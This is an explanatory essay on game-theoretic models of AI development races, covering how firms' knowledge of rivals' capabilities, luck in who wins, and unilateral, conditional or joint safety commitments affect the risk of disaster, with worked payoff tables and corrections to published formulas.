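# Rivals' Capabilities and Safety Commitments: What Happens in an AI Race When Firms Learn Who Is Ahead

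## What do racing firms promise, and what can they learn about each other?

An AI race is a competition between developers to be the first to build a very powerful artificial intelligence. The winner may gain enormously, but its system may also do enormous damage if it escapes its makers' control. Precautions take time and money, so developers have a reason to skimp on them. Safety commitments are promises meant to counter this incentive. They bind a firm to safer conduct, or to terms that make safer conduct more worthwhile, such as a pledge to give away part of any extremely large profit.

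How firms behave in a race, and whether they make and keep such promises, depends partly on what they know about one another. A firm that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead, while a firm that finds a rival close behind may decide that being careful would let the rival overtake it. News about rivals can therefore change how dangerous the race is and, separately, how much a firm wants to be bound by a promise.

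Both questions became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing", which meant developing AI no faster than safety work advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, firms may still be reluctant to slow down because they expect their competitors to keep going.

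### Speed against safety

Moving faster can leave firms with fewer resources and less time for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) If the market is large enough, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), when developers hurry, safety researchers have less time to work with the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

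Two firms are enough to produce the problem. Suppose that they are equally capable and that each can either work carefully or hurry. A careful firm's technology never causes a disaster, while a hurried firm's technology is safe with probability 0.8. If only one firm hurries, it wins; otherwise each has an even chance. The payoffs follow the scale that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use in *Racing to the Precipice*, their model of an AI race: 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe victory. The number *e* is the firms' enmity. At 0 a firm is as happy with the rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it finds that victory as bad as a disaster. With *e* at 0.5, the expected payoffs are these, with firm A's first:

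| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **Firm A hurries** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

A and B each get more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. Each ends up with 0.60 when it could have had 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent instead of zero.

Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

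When enmity is lower, with *e* at 0.2, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to be careful, because each gets 0.90, while a firm that hurries alone gets only 0.80. It is still an equilibrium for both to hurry, because a firm that stays careful against a hurrying rival gets 0.64, less than the 0.72 it would get by hurrying too. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

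The temptation can also be stronger than it appears in the table, because the rewards of haste often come before the harm. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe round earns a player more than a safe one whatever the rival does. At the end of the race, the player may lose everything, and the chance of this grows with the number of unsafe rounds.

Only some races are traps of this kind. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever conduct earns more. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In short races where unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, being unsafe was better for the developers as a group when the chance of a setback was below 0.33. When it was above 0.78, they settled on safety without any outside push. Between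 those figures, unsafe conduct spread even though they would all have done better by being safe. Promises are most useful in that middle range, which would presumably be wider if the model also counted harm to people outside the race.

### Promising alone, on condition, or together

A unilateral commitment binds one firm whatever its rivals do. Anthropic announced two in November 2026. As Parekh (2026) describes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In the example with *e* at 0.5, if only one firm promises care, its payoff drops from 0.60 to 0.40, and the danger stays at 20 per cent because the hurrying rival wins. Firms therefore have reason to keep their unilateral promises small. Anthropic's waiting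 period fits that pattern, since it is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

A conditional commitment binds a firm only as long as its rivals behave in a certain way. Suppose firm A can bind itself to be careful if B is careful and to hurry if B hurries. B then gets 0.75 from being careful and 0.60 from hurrying, so it chooses care. A's unilateral promise could not bring this about, but the conditional one works only if A can see how careful B is being early enough to respond.

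Han and colleagues included a conditional strategy that starts out safe and then copies the other developer's last move. In short races, it did not change the outcome. In long races, it did better against reckless developers than unconditional safety when outsiders were unlikely to catch and expose unsafe work, but worse when exposure was likely. Some AI developers have written conditions about their rivals into their safety policies.

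Under a joint commitment, several firms accept the same terms. In September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In his September essay, Amodei asks for more, including agreed limits on the rate of unchecked progress, but concedes that some coordination of this kind is legally difficult without government support. In the example, joint care raises both firms from 0.60 to 0.75, and each could then gain another 0.05 by secretly breaking the commitment.

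### What holds a firm to its word

The law can remove that temptation by punishing firms that break their promises. California's SB 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of the models they use internally (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The September accord, by contrast, creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the day's terms for the industry.

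Reputation also supports safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own strategy, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. It is limited because recruits, customers and journalists can reward only the practices they can see.

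A promise can also hold without a court enforcing it, because the firm still wants to keep it. When enmity is 0.2, two firms that have promised to act carefully have no reason to break their promises as long as each expects the other to keep its own. But this lasts only while the payoffs favor keeping the promise, and a firm may change its estimate of its payoffs when it learns how strong a rival is.

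### Capability, speed and safety effort

A firm that wants to know how far along a rival is may be asking about its capability, its current speed, or its safety effort. Capability is how fast the rival could develop the technology if it took no precautions, current speed is how fast it is actually developing it, and safety effort is how much care it takes. A highly capable firm may choose to move slowly, and two firms with equally good products may have taken very different risks to build them.

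(Fudenberg and Koh use "capability" differently. In their model it means the progress a firm has accumulated so far, the sum of all its past speeds. A firm that pauses keeps its capability in this sense while its speed falls to zero.)

Firms may react differently to news about a rival's capabilities than to news about its safety commitments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded both to their opponent's earlier actions and to their own position in the race. Those who were behind leaned more towards unsafe choices.

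A firm's current speed is hard to observe from outside. The public learned of Anthropic's training delay because Amodei disclosed it in an essay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By Parekh's account, the delay runs from November to January, so it had already begun when the essay appeared. Safety effort is probably even harder to observe. To address this, Anthropic proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices.

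Public benchmarks, the standard tests on which outsiders compare AI models, cannot fully show which firm is ahead, because outsiders can test only the models a firm has released. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, Maheshwari and colleagues write, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best released model. Staff were using it heavily, and the company had no plans to release it, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). By November, sources were telling Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

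A firm can widen its lead by using a hidden model internally. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" in a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). He said Astra had made the team so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months.

Benchmark rankings may also become a less reliable guide over time. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months between internal use and release will hide a larger difference in capability. Rivals do occasionally learn something about unreleased models. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude in proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more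 than 150 years. Competitors could infer from this that Anthropic had a strong model, but not how fast the company was progressing or how careful it was being.

### What changes when firms know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, a firm doesn't know any firm's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, it also knows every other firm's.

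In the first condition, firms don't know even their own capabilities. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that an organisation may know its staff and resources well and still not know how hard AI is to build or which route leads there. This is still partly true. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities. Today's developers are probably between the private and public information conditions, since they know a good deal about their own models and something about what their rivals could do a few months ago.

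The Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends the Nash equilibrium to cases where firms are unsure of the facts. Each firm has beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to what it can't see. Its strategy is a plan for what it will do given each thing it might know, such as each level of capability it might have. The plans are in equilibrium when no firm can raise its expected payoff by changing its own plan, given its beliefs and the others' plans.

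The two-firm example can also show how information affects the firms' choices. Suppose enmity is again 0.5, but one firm may be so far ahead that it wins even if it is careful and the other hurries. A firm that knows it has such a lead will be careful, because it gets 1 by being careful and 0.8 by hurrying. Firms that know they are level will both hurry, as before.

Learning who is ahead can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If two firms have a one-in-four chance of being level, are otherwise equally likely to lead, and don't know their positions, each does better by being careful whatever the other does, because hurrying would probably not change who wins. Both are careful, and the risk is zero. If they learn their positions, they hurry in the one case in four where they are level, and the overall risk rises to 5 per cent. If the chance that they are level is instead 80 per cent, firms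 that don't know their positions both hurry, and the risk is 20 per cent. Telling them their positions lowers it to 16 per cent, because a firm that discovers it has a big lead slows down.

Information that makes the race more dangerous can also make a safety commitment more valuable to the firms. If the firms are unlikely to be level and don't know whether they are, a joint promise to be careful is worth nothing to them, since they would be careful anyway. If they then learn that they are level, the race becomes more dangerous and the promise becomes worth 0.15 to each.

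When the firms are probably level, the promise is worth 0.15 to each before they learn who is ahead, but it is worth nothing to either once they learn that one has a big lead. If the agreement also required them to pick the winner by a 50-50 draw, the leader would lose 0.25 by signing and would refuse. But the race is safest when one firm is known to have a big lead, so a leader's refusal to sign doesn't by itself show that the danger has grown.

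A 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that firms should sometimes keep what they know about their own capabilities secret, because this makes the race safer. But they add in a footnote that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and therefore harder to reach needed agreements.

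## Does a race become more dangerous when every firm knows every capability?

In the race model that Armstrong and colleagues released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016, teams can choose how careful to be, and the leader can be ahead by a little or a lot, as with real firms. They write in the abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

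In the model, a race is always more dangerous when firms know their own capabilities than when they know no one's. If they also learn their rivals' capabilities, the danger can rise or fall, depending on how hostile the firms are and how much skill matters.

### The rules of the race

Each of *n* firms has a capability *c*, drawn independently of the others, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each firm chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

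As in the earlier two-firm example, a firm receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The disaster need not be the end of humanity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that a payoff of 0 could also represent an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology.

Taking every precaution always lowers a firm's score by one point, and the capability range μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 0.5, a firm with the highest possible capability that takes every precaution will lose to a firm with the lowest that takes none. If μ is 4, the one point is only a quarter of the range. A higher μ therefore makes the race safer in all three information conditions, unless the risk is already zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which skipping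 precautions gains little, which would amount to raising μ.

### How careful each firm will be

With no information, the firms are all in the same position and choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the firm and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the firm had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

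*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With private information, a firm of capability *x* knows how strong it is and can adjust its safety accordingly. Take two firms, and suppose that each sets its safety at some fixed fraction *k* of its capability. Its score is then (1 − *k*)*x*, so the more capable firm wins, and a firm of capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ. Scores are more tightly bunched than capabilities, because stronger firms spend part of their advantage on safety. A cut of ε therefore lets the firm overtake rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable than itself. The expected gain is ε*ekx*/((1 − *k*)μ) and the expected loss is ε*x*/μ. They balance when *k* = 1/(*e* + 1). For *n* firms, the same reasoning gives

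*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Strong firms are careful and weak ones gamble.

With public information, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the leader and the next firm. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. The laggard would therefore undercut the leader, which would have to lower its own safety level in response.

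This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. The laggard would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.3 to it. In general, undercutting a leader with safety *s* yields at most *s* − Δ and conceding yields (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*.

If the gap is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

The leader has no reason to lower its safety, since it is already winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) calculate in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the laggard's safety in such a race is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. In the example this is 0.3, which gives the two firms equal scores, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

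### The risk of disaster

Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the risk is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. With two firms, the stronger firm has an average capability of 2μ/3, and the average gap between them is μ/3. Putting these averages into the safety formulas gives the risks for low μ. At higher μ, some winners reach complete safety, and the formulas change because any further advantage can't make those winners safer.

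| Two firms | Risk at low μ | Risk at higher μ |
|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 1 − μ/(2*e*) if μ is below 2*e* | 0 |
| **Private information** | 1 − 2μ/(3(*e* + 1)) if μ is below *e* + 1 | (*e* + 1)²/(3μ²) |
| **Public information** | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ is below *e* | *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

For four combinations of enmity and capability range, the risks are:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
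|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, μ = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ***e* = 1, μ = 2** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ***e* = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| ***e* = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Knowing nothing is safest in every row. In the third row, though, public information is safer than private, which contradicts the abstract. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when both enmity and μ are low.

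### Where the order reverses

For two firms, the point at which the order changes is easy to find if μ is at least *e* + 1. Public information is riskier than private when

*e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) > (*e* + 1)²/(3μ²).

Multiplying both sides by 3μ² gives 3*e*μ − *e*² > (*e* + 1)², and therefore

μ > ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

When *e* is 0.5, the threshold is about 1.67, which agrees with the last row of the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues print (*e* + 1)³, but it should be (*e* + 1)². The cube would put the threshold at about 2.42 and make public information safer at μ = 2, but the risk there is higher with public information (0.23) than with private information (0.19).

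Public information is safer over a wider range of μ when enmity is lower. The threshold is about 2.5 when *e* is 0.2 and about 4.1 when *e* is 0.1. When *e* is above roughly 0.62, the formula gives a value below *e* + 1, where the formula doesn't hold. Public information is then riskier at every μ of *e* + 1 or more, and the actual threshold is somewhere below *e* + 1. When *e* is 0.8, it is about 1.54.

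At *e* = 1, the risk is the same under public and private information up to μ = 1, and higher under public information beyond that. The tie makes sense if we treat the race as an auction. A firm's capability is what the prize is worth to it, its score is its bid, and its safety is what it has left after paying. When the loser gets nothing, the winner has the same amount left on average whether or not the bidders know each other's valuations.

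But in the race, what is left over can't exceed 1, because no AI can be more than completely safe. A leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than one with a gap of 1, so part of its advantage is wasted. At *e* = 1 and μ = 2, this waste occurs only with public information, and it lowers the winner's average safety to 0.58, compared with 0.67 when information is private.

### Close rivals and weak rivals

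An example shows where the danger comes from. Suppose *e* is 0.5, μ is 2, and the firms have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each firm knows only its own capability, both consider themselves strong and take every precaution, so the risk is zero. If they know both capabilities, the leader, ahead by 0.1, can choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk is 80 per cent.

Now suppose that one firm has a capability of 1.0 and its rival 0.2. With private information, the stronger firm can't tell how weak its rival is. It chooses a safety level of 0.67 and wins with a 33 per cent risk of disaster. With public information, it sees that it is 0.8 ahead and takes every precaution, so the risk is zero.

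A race is dangerous under public information when the top two firms have similar capabilities, and under private information when every firm is weak. At these values of *e* and μ, the gap between the top two firms is large enough for complete safety in 56 per cent of races. The 23 per cent risk under public information comes entirely from the other 44 per cent, where the risk averages about 52 per cent.

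As μ grows, the top firms are less likely to be close in capability, and all the firms are less likely to be weak, but the second probability falls faster. The probability that two given firms are close falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ, while the probability that all *n* firms are weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because each firm has to draw a low capability. With two firms, *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 9.7 per cent with public information and 1.3 per cent with private information.

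When enmity is low, public information instead makes the race safer. As *e* approaches zero with μ at 2, the risk under public information disappears, because the laggard is content to let a careful leader win. Under private information the risk falls only to about 8 per cent. A weak firm that took more care could lose to an even weaker, less careful one, and it would rather win itself than let that happen, even with almost no enmity towards its rival.

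### Knowledge as a hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call their result a special case of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In the race model, the harm comes from how firms respond to accurate news about who is ahead, even though no one lies or wants a disaster.

Compared with keeping capabilities private, a policy of revealing them makes the race more dangerous on average, across all the gaps that might come to light. But revealing a large gap makes the race completely safe. A regulator who knew the firms' capabilities could not rely for long on announcing only the large gaps, because once firms understood the policy, they would take silence to mean that they were close.

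Armstrong and colleagues recommend secrecy only for races with higher μ or enmity. Where both are low, they suggest encouraging teams to share what they know. They also expect that anyone will have only limited control over what teams know. The advice is also hard to apply because it depends on which side of the threshold a race falls, and nobody knows how to measure μ for AI development.

Bostrom also describes a "commitment hazard", the risk that obtaining some information will weaken someone's ability to make a credible commitment. In his example, a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't swerve at the last moment, and the other driver, knowing this, has reason to give way. A commitment hazard differs from the harm in the race model, where no firm has made a promise.

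Learning about a rival's capability is also different from acquiring it. Publishing test results only shows firms how wide the gap in the model is, whereas publishing methods narrows it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) argues that if developers share their algorithms or source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so the final stages of the race will be closer.

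Bostrom worries mainly that the leader in a close race can no longer pause. If making a finished AI controllable takes six more months of work, a leader who is less than six months ahead would lose the lead by doing that work, possibly to a less careful developer.

### More firms in the race

Adding firms makes the race more dangerous under no information, unless the risk stays at zero, and it always does so under public information. With private information it depends on μ. The risks for two and five firms, with *e* at 0.5, are:

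| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 firms, μ = 2** | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **5 firms, μ = 2** | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| **2 firms, μ = 5** | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| **5 firms, μ = 5** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

With no information, each firm in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With public information, a larger field leaves the leader less room for safety precautions because the average gap between the top two firms is smaller. That gap is μ/(*n* + 1), so when μ is 2 it shrinks from 0.67 with two firms to 0.33 with five.

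Under private information, a firm of a given capability takes less care when it has more rivals, but a larger field is also more likely to contain a strong firm, which will win and be careful. When *e* is 0.5 and μ is above about 3.8, the second effect makes a race between five firms safer than a race between two.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Splitting groups up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure the separated groups forgot each other's capabilities.

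Other work gives different reasons to worry about adding firms to a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* shows that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Bostrom adds that a large enough group of competitors will probably include one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The race model leaves out this possibility because its firms differ only in capability, with the same enmity and view of disaster. It may therefore understate the danger of adding firms, especially under private information, where it sometimes finds that adding them makes the race safer.

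### What the result depends on

In the model, each firm chooses its safety level only once, at the same time as the others. A real developer might become much more careful if its leaders came to think their system was dangerous. Firms might also watch each other and match any increase in care, as in the conditional commitments some developers have made. Neither can happen in the model, so it shows only what firms do without an agreement and can't show whether information would help them keep one.

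The firm with the higher score is also certain to win, however small the difference. This is why a close race is so dangerous when capabilities are public. A firm that would otherwise be certain to lose can guarantee a win with a tiny cut in safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this certainty a strong assumption and replace it with a chance of winning that rises with a firm's score. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs and also allows the leading firm to lose.

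With public information, firms also learn each other's capabilities exactly. A benchmark result reflects both a firm's skill and how much it has skimped on safety, so it is closer to what the race model calls a score than to capability. A firm that confused the two could badly misjudge the capability gap between itself and its rivals.

Finally, only the winner's safety matters in the model. A reckless laggard harms no one because its AI is never used. The claim that a large, known gap makes the race safe depends heavily on this assumption. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that a laggard too far behind to win has a safety level of 1 − *e*, so at an enmity of 0.5 its AI would have an even chance of causing a disaster if the laggard finished and used it. The leader's precautions would not be enough to prevent that.

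## Does the answer change when the stronger firm can lose?

In the 2013 model, the firm with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) also let luck affect the result. They write about two states racing to build a military technology, but the mathematics is the same for two firms.

They conclude that public information is safer than private unless a firm with a small lead is very likely to win the race. Luck makes races safer, whatever the firms know. But the conclusion about public information depends on a formula that is inconsistent with the rest of the model, and a direct calculation for the case they simulate doesn't support it.

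### What a small lead is worth

As before, a firm's score is its capability minus its safety level. If one firm's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the outcome approaches the 2013 rule that the higher score always wins. The leader's chances at three values of *m* are:

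| | *m* = 1 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 52% | 65% | 88% |
| **Lead of 0.5** | 62% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low for a new kind of technology, because researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. They expect it to be high when the technology improves on an existing one. In a forum summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example of luck from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor. Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already discovered that graphite would work but failed to apply it.

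### How luck makes firms more careful

Luck matters most to firms that know they are level. In the 2013 model such firms take no precautions at all, because whichever is slightly more careful is sure to lose. Now suppose that both have safety level *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises from one half by *m*ε/4. As in the earlier calculation for firms with no information, winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of *m*ε*es*/4 and an expected loss of ε/2. The two balance when

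*s* = 2/(*me*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With enmity at 0.9, level firms choose a safety level of 0.11 when *m* is 20 and 0.37 when *m* is 6. Once *m* is below about 2.2, they take every precaution even though they know they are neck and neck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that under no information and private information, risk rises with decisiveness (*m*) unless risk is already zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher when *m* is very large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once *m* is above 20.

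They also find that private information is always at least as risky as no information, as in the 2013 model. A firm that knows nothing about its own strength has an even chance of being the stronger one, so it has more to lose by cutting corners than a firm that knows it is weak.

They explain that when luck also affects who wins, public information still makes races with a large gap safer and close ones more dangerous. But as *m* falls, the danger in close races shrinks quickly, because the rivals' scores are nearly equal and a little luck can change which of them wins. With private information, they argue, the scores of winner and loser are usually further apart, so a little luck rarely changes the winner and firms become more careful only slowly.

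Their simulation sets μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less risky above that. With no luck involved, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49 per cent in both conditions at these settings.

### Is public information really safer?

At least in the August 2023 version of the paper, the formula for private information treats luck as if it were added to the firms' capabilities, but in the contest function luck acts on their scores. Scores are more tightly bunched than capabilities, so without luck, a small cut in safety lets a firm overtake many rivals. Luck spreads the scores out, which makes the cut less useful. The formula leaves out this effect, so it overstates how reckless firms would be.

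The third row of this table comes from solving numerically for the firms' best choices, using the contest function itself. The risks are for μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9.

| | *m* = 4 | *m* = 6 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Private information, paper's formula** | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| **Private information, solved directly** | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| **Public information** | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

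The ranking flips a little below *m* = 6 under the paper's formula, much as it does in the published simulation, but private information is safer at both values of *m* under the direct solution.

There is also a simple argument for private information when luck matters a great deal. Suppose *m* is so low that a firm that knew which rival it faced would never cut its safety, whichever rival that was. Then a firm that doesn't know has no reason to cut its safety either. So if public information makes the race completely safe, private information does too.

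A race that is safe with private information isn't always safe with public information. A firm that knows it is far behind will probably lose anyway, so it has little reason to care how safe its own AI would be. The same firm might be careful if it thought its rival could be weak too. When *m* is 1.5, for example, the race in the table is completely safe with private information but carries a small risk with public information.

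Public information can still be safer than private information. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, it is safer in the 2013 model, and therefore also in a race with very little luck. But when *m* is 2.5, the same race is completely safe only if capabilities are private. In this case, more luck favours private information, which is the opposite of what Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude.

The calming effect of luck itself is better supported. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states in the same kind of contest, where each can pause or race with a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If the states are level and the loser gets nothing, then with *m* at 10 a state will match its rival's pause only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With *m* at 5, which gives luck a larger role, 0.76 times is enough. There is some experimental support too. According to *Falling Behind Drives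 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people in earlier contest experiments often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take what firms know as given. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) lets a lab choose whether to publish proof that it has found a dangerous capability. The proof helps others defend themselves, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind. The rival may then speed up if it can still catch up, whereas an insurmountable lead would discourage it. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most when rivals speed up, so in Ding's model they stay silent more often.

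Openness can also help in ways that a model with one round of choices leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that firms push a dangerous technology further when they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped.

### A cliff that rewards tiny risks

Critics had objected to the all-or-nothing contest before Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post co-written by Nuño Sempere, compares the payoffs in such a contest to a cliff. A firm just behind can jump to the top by taking a tiny extra risk, and a risk that small can never outweigh a gain of fixed size.

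The post replaces the cliff with a slope and derives a rule for when a firm should move resources away from safety. It should do so only if

(relative fall in its own safety) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

If the firms are equally careful, the right-hand side equals their enmity. Suppose two level firms each have a safety level of 0.8, with enmity at 0.9 and *m* at 6. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, or 1.25 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51.5 per cent, a relative increase of 3 per cent. The ratio of 1.25 to 3 is about 0.42, which is below 0.9, so the firm gains from the cut. Such cuts stop being worthwhile at a safety level of 0.37, the same answer as before. In the 2013 contest, any cut would double the firm's chance of winning.

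The post adds that uncertainty about a rival's capability has a similar effect to luck, since a firm can't be sure that a small cut to safety will put it ahead. That helps explain why public information looks so dangerous in the 2013 model, where it is the only condition in which a firm knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

One reply to the post argues that real races mostly have no such cliff, because firms are unsure who will win and a firm that comes second can still capture a lot of value. It concludes that giving teams somewhat more information about each other probably does no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues include uncertainty about who will win, but a valuable second place fits their model less well. Lower enmity makes a rival's safe victory less bad for the loser, yet only one firm ever gets to use its technology.

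Another reply is that the pressure to cut safety may come from advantages that build up during the race. In a race with hundreds of rounds, a firm that invests more in capabilities earns more money and power in each round and can use them in the next. Cutting safety would then benefit the firm even if narrowly losing were not much worse than winning. A model with one round can't capture this.

### When the loser's AI can also cause a disaster

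So far, only the winner's precautions have mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from 0.5, where both sides count equally, to 1, as in the original model.

Each firm then has less reason to be careful. When γ is 0.5, only half of the benefit of a firm's precautions goes to its own victory. The other half makes its rival's victory safer, and that is worth only 1 − *e* as much to the firm. With no information, this multiplies the safety level by

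γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*),

which is 0.55 when γ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.9. With μ at 1.44 and *m* at 6, safety falls from 0.95 to 0.52, and the risk of disaster rises from about 5 per cent to 48 per cent.

The incentive resembles that of a country whose emissions mostly warm other countries. But weak firms take more care when their safety matters even if they lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect is weaker than the first. In their simulations with public information, at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, risk rises steadily as the loser's safety counts for more. These simulations don't use the faulty formula for private information.

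They suggest that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable developers and less to the weakest. Sharing safety knowledge with the leader could help.

A weighted average may understate the danger. If two finished systems can each cause a disaster independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding disaster is 64 per cent, but the weighted average is 80 per cent. The model fits a series of risky tests better than it fits two firms that both release dangerous products.

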